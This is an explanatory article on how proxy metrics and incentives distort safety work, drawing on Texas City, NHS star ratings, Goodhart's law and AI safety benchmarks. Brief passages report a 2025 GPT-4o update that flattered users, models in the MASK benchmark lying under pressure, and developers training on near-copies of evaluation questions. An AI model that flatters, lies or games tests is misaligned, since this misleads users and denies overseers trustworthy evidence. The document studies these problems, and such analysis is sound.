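# How incentives and poor metrics distort safety work in AI and biosecurity organisations

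## What organisations can and cannot measure about safety

Some organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters that are rare, severe and in some cases unprecedented. In artificial intelligence, they include teams that try to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon or from acting against its operators. In biology, they include laboratories, committees and regulators that try to contain dangerous pathogens. In most years no disaster happens, even when the safety work fails. Managers who have to set budgets, promote researchers or decide whether a site may stay open therefore rely on other measures, such as test scores, inspection results, or counts of papers or incidents.

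These stand-in measures are often useful, and sometimes nothing better is available. They can also draw effort away from preventing the disaster they stand for, usually gradually and without anyone deciding that they should. Safety researchers call this drift. It is hard to establish whether it happened in a given case, because poor safety has many causes besides bad metrics.

Several kinds of organisation work on AI safety and biosecurity, and none of them can directly measure the probability of a disaster. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety teams, which design safeguards and run evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Outside evaluators, such as METR in California, test models they did not build, generally with access granted by the developer. Some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security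 Institute. Universities and non-profit institutes do much of the research, and their public and philanthropic funders must choose between projects whose effect on risk they cannot observe. In biosecurity, a biosafety committee inside a university or company reviews experiments before they begin, and regulators check the laboratories themselves. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program registers and inspects laboratories that hold select agents, which are the pathogens and toxins on a federal list.

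### Outcomes, outputs and indicators

What they can observe falls under a handful of terms from management and industrial safety.

| Term | Meaning | Example in AI | Example in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens in the world as a result of the work | Nobody uses the model to carry out a serious attack | Nobody catches a pathogen from the laboratory |
| Output | What the organisation itself does or makes | Number of evaluations a team completes | Number of staff who finish safety training |
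| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly | Share of dangerous requests that the model refuses in a test | Share of items that the laboratory passes at inspection |
| Target | A measure to which someone attaches reward, approval or punishment | A refusal rate that the model must reach before release | An inspection score that the laboratory needs to stay open |
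| Leading indicator | A measure of conditions that people believe come before harm | Number of known security flaws still open | Share of safety cabinets overdue for testing |
| Lagging indicator | A count of harms or failures that have already happened | Confirmed cases of misuse after release | Infections that staff report |

The same number can be both a proxy and a target. An inspection score is a proxy for containment, and it also becomes a target once a laboratory's permission to operate depends on it. This matters because measures tend to stop tracking their goals once people use them for control, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

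In AI, the most common proxies for safety are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores describe only the model, whereas safety is a property of the whole system of model, users, operators and incentives. (AUC, short for area under the curve, is a common performance score.) They accept that good scores are necessary but deny that they establish safety on their own, since accidents can happen while every part works to specification. However, a test of the model alone is still informative if the model plainly lacks a dangerous ability, provided that the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out.

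Kroll and colleagues also borrow a distinction from systems safety, a branch of engineering. A loss is the harm itself, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. The distinction matters when choosing a metric because an organisation may have no losses to count, but hazards exist even when nothing has gone wrong, and people can look for them.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) made much the same case for leading indicators. BP set up the eleven-member panel, usually called the Baker Panel, after an explosion at its Texas City refinery. The panel reasoned that past accidents are a poor guide to the next one because major refinery accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes. It wanted companies to track measures such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, alongside lagging counts of what had already gone wrong. It added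 that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

### What a clean record can rule out

How poor a guide the past is can be worked out. Suppose that a laboratory has the same chance *p* of a serious accident every year, and that one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* years without an accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest yearly risk that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

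*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a laboratory goes 20 years without a serious accident, the 95% upper bound on its annual chance of one is about 14%. A laboratory with that level of risk would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of going 20 years without a serious accident. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 accident-free laboratory-years, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

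The 14% figure is an upper bound on a laboratory's yearly risk after twenty clean years, not an estimate of that risk. Engineering analysis and the experience of similar sites may point to a much lower risk. The clean record itself adds little to what people already believed. A laboratory with a yearly risk of 1% has an 82% chance of twenty clean years, and one with a yearly risk of 5% has a 36% chance, so such a record is only a little over twice as likely at the safer laboratory.

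The same arithmetic applies to a safety officer's career. An officer who halves the yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1% raises the chance of an accident-free decade from 82% to 90%. A performance reviewer could not detect that improvement in the accident record. An officer who let the risk double to 4% would still have a two-in-three chance of an accident-free decade.

Pooling records from several laboratories helps, but it can obscure a badly run one. Thirty laboratories with ten accident-free years each provide 300 laboratory-years of data, but the resulting upper bound on the accident rate applies only to their average. In AI, pooling over time is even less informative because developers keep replacing their models, so last year's uneventful deployment involved a different system.

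All of this assumes that people notice and record every accident. If a laboratory detects only half of its accidents, the bound from twenty years without a recorded accident doubles to about 28%. Williams, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that the known cases dramatically undercount the real ones. Infections without symptoms may go unnoticed, while the origin of a major outbreak is hard to prove and whoever caused it has strong reasons to hide it. The recorded cases are of moderate severity, in relatively open countries, and involve pathogens for which natural infection is not a credible explanation. In 2022, wastewater monitoring in the Netherlands detected poliovirus from a laboratory worker with no symptoms, whose infection would probably have gone unrecorded otherwise.

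Even a complete count would consist mostly of infections that spread no further, but the danger is the rare one that starts an epidemic. There is also little evidence about which precautions work, because few incidents are investigated promptly, so guidance relies on expert opinion and analogies with fields like aviation and nuclear power. Some researchers use forecasts instead. Williams and colleagues describe a large tournament in which people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens before 2100 at 1%. Biosecurity experts put it at 3%, and nobody can yet tell which estimate is closer.

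### The injury rate at Texas City

When a harm is too rare to count, an organisation may count a more common one instead. BP did this, and two investigations documented the result in unusual detail.

On 23 March 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery restarted a processing unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. The level indicator showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people. Contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal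 injuries, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

The refinery's record was real, and BP used the standard American measure, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 employees work in a year. BP also counted deaths, giving each the same weight as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business.

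The injury rate measures personal safety, such as slips, falls, strains and vehicle accidents. Preventing explosions is part of process safety, which means preventing unintended releases of dangerous material or energy. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the injury rate in a normal year. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety at its five US refineries, which gave it false confidence. Other companies did this too. US regulations required companies to record injuries but not to keep any comparable count for process safety, so the injury rate was the figure they all had.

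BP tracked some precursors of an explosion at Texas City, though nobody measured the risk of an explosion itself. Reported losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Unlike counts of rare events, these counts are large enough that a rise of about half in two years is far too big to put down to chance. Fuller reporting might account for part of the rise, although the panel thought that BP's system probably led to underreporting. Using a precursor requires an assumption, in this case that leaks and explosions share causes, which is reasonable in a refinery.

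Other precursor figures were less reliable. Some of BP's refineries counted overdue pipe inspections by whole piping system and others by single measuring point, so nobody could compare their figures. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported almost no overdue inspections, yet the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes that were overdue. Near-miss records were also incomplete. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified eight earlier releases from the vent system that failed in 2005, but BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level instrument in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. This is an example of normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed.

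Any bad news tended to get lost before it reached senior managers. Staff combined the refineries' figures, and a 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety but omitted three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. People inside the refinery knew more. Its annual safety plan warned on 15 March 2005 that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

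The panel asked BP for an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and neither investigation concluded that companies should measure less. Twenty years after the explosion, the Board listed the development and tracking of such indicators among the industry's advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

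### When a metric is to blame

When a disaster follows good safety scores, blaming the metric is often a mistake. Showing that a metric distorted safety work requires evidence that the measure improved or held steady, that the goal suffered, and that the incentive explains the gap better than ignorance, lack of money or bad luck.

Most of the difficulty in showing that an incentive caused a safety failure is ruling out other explanations, but each explanation predicts different evidence. If the cause was bad luck, conditions should not have declined before the accident. If money ran short, rewarded and unrewarded work should both have slipped. If people didn't know about a problem, they should change course once someone tells them. If an incentive was the cause, rewarded work should hold up while other work declines, and this pattern should shift when the reward moves to different work.

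A proxy can also fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. Kroll and colleagues cite an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but still missed it. Ignorance is enough to explain this failure, and the remedy was to choose a better proxy rather than change the incentives.

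Texas City is harder to judge. Nobody disputes that the injury rate improved while process safety got worse. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that safety made up 10% of the refinery's bonus plan and that in 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in it. The most telling evidence is the completion rate for follow-up tasks from process safety reviews, which was 95% in 2002. This rate was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 it had fallen to 79%. The refinery's own process safety manager dated the decline from that change. A BP vice-president also told the Board that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

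Cost-cutting is the serious alternative explanation for the explosion. BP targeted budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. EHS Today reported that Carolyn Merritt, then the Board's chair, agreed when asked whether its conclusions came down to continued cost-cutting in the face of warnings. Yet the refinery was not short of money, since it made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. Cost was also a target, and half of the bonus depended on it. Ignorance explains less, because three incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 had already shown the company that injury data were no guide to process risk. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel does not settle any of this, because its charter kept it from investigating the cause of the explosion and it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld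 safety money. Most likely, years of cost-cutting caused the refinery to deteriorate, and executives who were watching the injury rate saw no reason to stop.

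## What happens to a measure once it becomes a target

In the 1970s, decades before the explosion at Texas City, an economist and a psychologist each described what tends to go wrong when people use a number for control. Most people now know their work through a slogan that neither of them wrote and that is much broader than what they wrote.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the slogan

Charles Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his research as an adviser at the Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. This implied that the Bank could restrain the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, and the limits ended in 1971. The relationship broke down in 1972 and 1973, when broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest,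 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart thinks the reform itself explains much of this growth, because banks that were now free to compete offered much better rates to attract deposits, though critics blamed lax monetary policy.

The same relationship held up for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main measure, and this favours Goodhart's explanation. In most developed countries at the time, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. A general economic upheaval ought to have disturbed the other measures just as much.

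Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a jocular footnote, written for a 1975 conference in Australia. In the wording given in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when people collected the data.

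Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the work as well as to the number. In Texarkana, around 1970, a school programme paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items. This ruined the scores as a measure of what the children knew and used up lesson time.

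The slogan "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination results in 1997, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. It states a tendency as a certainty. Campbell described a matter of degree, but the slogan implies that a measure fails as soon as someone makes it a target. It also says that the measure itself fails, whereas Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between quantities, which can collapse while the measure stays informative. In Britain, the growth of broad money surged and fell back before inflation did, so it could still have served as a warning after the Bank's equation had failed.

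### Four ways for a score and its goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Their examples are generic, such as wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism is easy to imagine in AI or biosafety.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selection alone. If a score reflects both safety and luck, picking the top scorer also selects for luck. Suppose an AI developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that refuses dangerous requests most often in a test. Some of that version's lead will come from requests that happened to suit it, so it will probably do less well on new ones, even though nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic form of Goodhart's law, and as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

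*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Suppose that, among most biological laboratories, fewer reported accidents mean fewer accidents. A funder who looks for the lowest count may still end up with laboratories where nobody reports anything. Something similar may have happened in 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people and users' approval proved a poor guide to good answers.

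*Causal* Goodhart arises when an intervention breaks the link between score and goal. Suppose experienced laboratory staff have fewer accidents and also do better on a biosafety quiz. A university that notices the correlation might drill all its staff on the quiz. Scores would rise without anyone gaining experience, and the quiz would no longer distinguish experienced people from well-drilled ones. The injury rate at Texas City is arguably another example, since preventing slips and falls did not make the pipes safer. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to people who understand the system correctly, because their own action changes it.

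*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a developer must pass an outside evaluator's test before releasing a model, and its engineers train the model on close copies of the questions. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model would respond to anything else. The second party may already have wanted something different, or the reward may create the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases that involve a reward "cobra effects", after a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

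The right remedy depends on which mechanism is distorting the measure. Even if all staff are honest, some of those selected for high scores may have just been lucky. And if a quiz is used to judge experience but doesn't measure it, catching people who cheat won't fix that.

### Choosing the safest of 100 laboratories

The effect of luck is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a funder wants to place a risky project in the safest of 100 laboratories but can see only their inspection scores. Each laboratory's score is

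*M* = *S* + *N*

where *S* is its true safety and *N* is error, meaning everything else that moves the score, such as which freezer the inspector happened to open. Take the average laboratory as zero on both. Assume that *S* and *N* are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), each with a variance of 1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

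The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning laboratory can therefore expect a score of about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. To find how much of that score is safety, multiply it by the share of the variance that comes from *S*:

expected *S* = *M* × Var(*S*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*N*)) = *M* / 2

So the winner's expected true safety is about 1.77, half of what its score suggests.

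Suppose that some laboratories start rehearsing for inspections and others do not. Their scores then differ more for reasons unrelated to safety, and the variance of *N* rises to 3. *M* now has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the expected winning score rises to about 5.02. Only a quarter of the variance comes from safety, so the winner's expected true safety is about 1.25.

| How the funder chooses | Expected score of the chosen laboratory | Its expected true safety |
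|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By a score with no error | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| By a score with error variance 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| By a score with error variance 3 | 5.02 | 1.25 |

Gaming raises the winning score by about 41% and cuts the winner's true safety by about 29%. A funder who compared only winning scores across rounds would conclude that laboratories were getting safer.

Choosing by the gamed score is still far better than choosing at random. Choosing from more laboratories also does not backfire in this model. If the funder could choose from 1,000 laboratories at the original level of error, the winner's expected score would rise to about 4.58 and its expected safety to about 2.29. The score would exaggerate the winner's safety by more, but the winner would also be safer on average. This result depends on safety and error following bell curves. If extreme errors are much more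 common than extreme differences in safety, the top score may consist almost entirely of error.

The score becomes useless on average only if gaming reduces safety, for instance because staff rehearse when they should be maintaining equipment. If the variance of *N* is 3, the score becomes useless when the correlation between *S* and *N* reaches about −0.58. If the correlation is more negative than that, the funder would do better to choose at random.

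If every laboratory gains one point by rehearsing, their ranking and the funder's choice stay the same, but a pass mark becomes easier to meet. Suppose a regulator lets laboratories operate if they score at least 2. At the original level of error, about 8% would pass, with an average true safety of 1.32. After every laboratory gains a point, about 24% would pass, and the average true safety of those that pass would fall to 0.92.

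### Ambulances and emergency departments in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) provided a rough test of these ideas from 2001, when the Department of Health began publishing a yearly star rating for each NHS trust, a local body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted as key. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and examined its results up to about 2004.

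The ambulance figures suggest that the sanctions mattered a lot. From 1996, trusts were expected to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 this became a key target for the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Emergency departments had a target for patients to spend no more than four hours there, and the percentage of patients for whom trusts had to meet it rose each year. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

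By the end of March 2003, English trusts reported virtually nobody waiting more than twelve months for planned hospital treatment. Governments in the rest of the United Kingdom published no star ratings and did not tie performance to direct sanctions. The share of patients on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and reported waits in those countries had not generally improved.

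There was also plenty of gaming. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls should tail off unevenly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%, and it was unclear when the clock should start. There were strong allegations that some trusts moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where it was easier to reach patients in time.

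Doctors reported that hospital managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have kept those ambulances from other emergencies. One trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed. In the worst documented case, an eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target did not cover. 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that is probably an undercount.

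Bevan and Hood also describe two problems that Soviet planners had faced earlier. If next year's target depends on this year's results, managers avoid doing too well. If everyone has the same fixed target, those above it can let their performance fall towards it. Trying to fix one problem tends to make the other worse. English ambulance trusts seem to have aimed to reach the 75% target rather than beat it.

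Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically and trusts supplied much of it. When a trust meets its targets, a ministry cannot tell from the figures whether all is well, unmeasured care has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has altered the data.

The evidence does allow some rough checks, though. For 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey remembered being seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The official figures look inflated, but patients' accounts improved too. For ambulances, relabelling journeys of eight to nine minutes could have raised a trust's recorded share of calls reached within eight minutes from 40% to 70%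 only if 30% of its calls fell within that extra minute. Changing the definition of an emergency, or the moment when the clock started, could have had a larger effect.

Most likely, waits did get shorter, but by less than the official figures suggested, and some patients suffered as a result. The journalist Nicholas Timmins later wrote that there was "no doubt" that the system worked in England, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times. LSE quotes him in an account of Bevan's research there, so it had an interest in the favourable verdict. Shorter waits also don't show whether treatment improved. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care.

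### Does every safety metric fail once people use it for control?

Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from cases like these. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can measure safety directly, so every safety metric is a proxy.
2. Using a proxy for control puts pressure on it, because people select for high scores or try to raise their own.
3. Pressure widens the gap between the proxy and safety.
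4. A metric with a widened gap no longer helps anyone to choose or improve.
5. Therefore, any safety metric used for control will fail.

Nearly every safety metric is a proxy, at least where the goal is to prevent a rare disaster. Parts of the goal are easier to measure. For example, containment depends partly on air flowing into the containment room rather than out of it, which an instrument can measure. But air can flow the right way while a staff member carries an infection home. Bevan and Hood argue that every system of targets uses a part to represent the whole, so someone must be willing to assume that the rest does not matter.

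Using a measure for control puts pressure on it, but the amount of pressure varies enormously. For years, some ambulance trusts missed the eight-minute response target by a wide margin. Reported performance jumped once managers' reputations and jobs depended on the target, which also gave them a reason to cheat. A number that a safety team looks at every month but nobody rewards is under much less pressure, though it may also change less.

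Pressure widens the gap created by luck, as the laboratory example shows. It less reliably widens the gap created by gaming, which needs an opportunity as well as a motive. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, the share of organisations that gamed ranged from 7%, in spot checks for deliberate misreporting of waiting lists, to 33%, among ambulance trusts. The true share may well be higher, because most of the evidence came to light by chance. These findings are weaker than the claim that managing by targets "always creates gaming", which a short University of Oxford news item, *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, attributes to Bevan and Hood. Bevan and Hood also describe organisations that volunteered their failures, such as St George's in London, which suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results.

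A wider gap between a metric and what it measures does not necessarily make the metric useless, because a metric can mislead people about how much safety they have and still help them get more of it. In the laboratory example, the gamed score exaggerates the winner's safety fourfold, but choosing by that score is still much better than choosing at random. In England, patients reported shorter stays in emergency departments while hospitals were manipulating the figures. Bevan and Hood wanted to redesign the targets rather than abolish them, partly because the alternatives had well-known problems.

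Anyone who uses a safety metric for control should expect it to overstate progress, and may get less safety than before if raising the score takes effort away from unmeasured work. How bad this gets depends on how much pressure people are under, how much room they have to game the metric, and how closely the metric is tied to the goal. Ambulance trusts had plenty of room to game theirs because they recorded their own times and interpreted the definitions themselves. The eye clinic harmed patients without falsifying anything, because its metric, new appointments, was only loosely tied to saving their sight. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) likewise treats tying a metric more closely to the true goal as a separate design problem, while accepting that some distortion is unavoidable.

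Waiting times are a fairly easy case on each of these counts. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so the proxy is partly the goal. They also know roughly how long they waited, which is why a survey could reveal that the official figures were too favourable. But when an organisation works to prevent an engineered pandemic, the people at risk won't notice if its scores rise while the real risk stays the same, so someone would have to look for the discrepancy deliberately.

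## How pay, careers and funding favour safety work that can be counted

The English eye clinic that delayed its follow-ups harmed patients while reporting accurate figures. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains how an accurate measure can have this effect. Holmström and Milgrom asked how far an employee's pay should depend on the tasks an employer can measure when the job also includes tasks it can't. In one of their examples, a teacher earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and so spends less time teaching creative thinking. They showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job accurately.

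### A bonus for one task out of two

Suppose that a safety researcher at an AI company divides her effort between running evaluations, which her manager can count, and looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which he cannot. Call her effort on evaluations *a* and her effort on the search *b*. She cares about both equally and gets a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of either. The manager adds a bonus *B* for each unit of *a*. Her effort costs her

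(*a*² + *b*²)/2 + 0.5*ab*

The squares mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term means that work on one task makes the other harder, because both draw on the same time and attention. She chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

(1 + *B*)*a* + *b* − (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − 0.5*ab*

At her best choice, a little more effort on either task costs her exactly what it brings in:

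*a* + 0.5*b* = 1 + *B*

*b* + 0.5*a* = 1

Solving the two equations gives *a* = (2 + 4*B*)/3 and *b* = (2 − 2*B*)/3.

| Bonus *B* | Evaluations *a* | Search for unknown dangers *b* | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a bonus of 1, she works 50% harder than she did without one, and her manager sees three times as many evaluations. But she has stopped looking for unknown dangers, although she cares about them as much as before. She isn't cheating, and the count is correct.

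Whether the manager has made a mistake depends on how the two tasks combine. If safety is *a* + *b*, the bonus works. If safety depends on whichever task gets less effort, any bonus does harm. If safety is *a* × *b*, a bonus of 0.25 raises it from 0.44 to 0.50, a bonus of 0.5 leaves it at 0.44, and a bonus of 1 reduces it to zero. The product is probably the closest of these to real safety work, since a well-run test for the wrong danger is worth little, and so is noticing a danger that nobody then tests for.

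The result also depends on the term 0.5*ab*. Without it, the researcher would put an effort of 1 into the search whatever the bonus. If the tasks helped each other, so that the term was −0.5*ab*, a bonus of 1 would raise her effort on the search from 2 to about 2.67. Such a benefit is plausible for someone who gets ideas about new dangers while watching models misbehave in routine tests. With the original term, if she valued the search at 2 instead of 1, she would not abandon it until the bonus reached 3, but each increase in the bonus would still reduce her effort on it by the same amount.

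The manager could avoid the problem by rewarding both tasks equally, since a bonus of 1 for each would raise both efforts to 1.33. That requires some measure of the search. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a bonus based on a poor measure should be small, because it makes pay depend partly on luck and employees want compensation for that risk. The bonus for the well-measured task should then be small too. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the two tasks to different people.

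The example leaves out much about real organisations. A good manager reads a researcher's work and talks to her, so *b* is rarely invisible. Pay may also change how much people care about a task, which the example holds fixed. Even so, *b* looks much like the follow-up tasks that Texas City staff let slip after BP dropped them from the bonus formula.

### Papers, trainees and renewals

The people who award jobs, promotions and grants to safety researchers cannot see each candidate's effect on risk, so they have to compare candidates on what they can see: publications, citations, benchmark results and the number of people each has trained. Countable work can therefore help a researcher's career, even though few earn a bonus for each paper.

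Counting publications changes what researchers do, but it is less clear whether it makes their work worse. In the 1990s, Australia began to distribute some university funding according to the number of publications. Linda Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications*, found that output rose sharply, most of all in less influential journals. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) re-examined the case in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* and found that the impact of Australian research had improved over the period. Neither study concerned safety research, where a count of papers probably misses more of the useful work. For example, the most useful thing a safety researcher does in a year may be to warn a developer privately, which will not appear on a list of publications.

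Grant renewals favour quick results even if the funder doesn't prefer them. Suppose a funder gives two-year grants and renews only those that have produced a result. One researcher refines an existing benchmark and is almost certain to have a paper by the renewal date. Another works on a problem with a 20% chance of a breakthrough in any year. The second researcher has a 36% chance of a result within two years, so there is a 64% chance that the funder will drop the project. Over ten years, the project would have an 89% chance of success.

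Counting the trainees who take safety jobs can overstate a programme's effect, because some would have taken those jobs anyway. If 80 of a programme's 100 graduates take jobs in AI safety, but 60 would have done so without it, the programme has added 20 people to the field. It could report a higher figure by admitting more applicants who already had job offers.

An institute also has to satisfy its host. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. In its *Final Report* (2024), Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote that an institute inside a larger organisation needs incentives that match its host's, and that both sides must recognise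 the match. He thought the institute had put too little work into university politics. His account suggests that approval from donors and peers was not enough to keep the institute open. However, it gives only one side and describes a failure of relationships and administration, so it is not evidence that publication counts distorted the institute's research.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

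Benchmark scores appeal to funders and researchers because anyone can compute them and compare them across models. A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, studied how much of a model's safety score simply reflected its general capability. They called their paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024), their word for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

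The researchers first collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could reduce each model's scores to a single number, which captured about three-quarters of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

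The correlation between a model's general ability and its score was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore have improved its scores on both by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, the correlation was nearly −0.9, meaning that more capable models scored as less safe. Results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, depended on the formula used. A common score that mixes calibration with accuracy was strongly correlated with ability, while a measure of calibration error alone was only weakly related to it.

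A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained, so these benchmarks measured more than ability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters most for credit and funding, because a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a safety team achieved anything. Ren and colleagues wanted benchmark designers to report the correlation with ability and to look for measures that greater ability alone would not improve. They did not show that researchers had chosen easy benchmarks to look productive.

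These correlations were measured on models from 2024 and earlier. Some of the same researchers later followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), in which Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by first establishing what a model believed and then giving it a reason to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many models that did well on older tests of truthfulness lied readily when pressured in this way.

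Funders had a reason to care about the distinction before anyone measured it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that work on alignment, which it defines as getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, also makes those systems more useful. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do the part that increases usefulness, so a government or foundation that funds it may add little, and may even replace work a company would have paid for itself. The paper advises public-interest funders to start with the projects that reduce risk the most relative to how much they increase usefulness, and to move to projects with lower ratios as their budgets grow.

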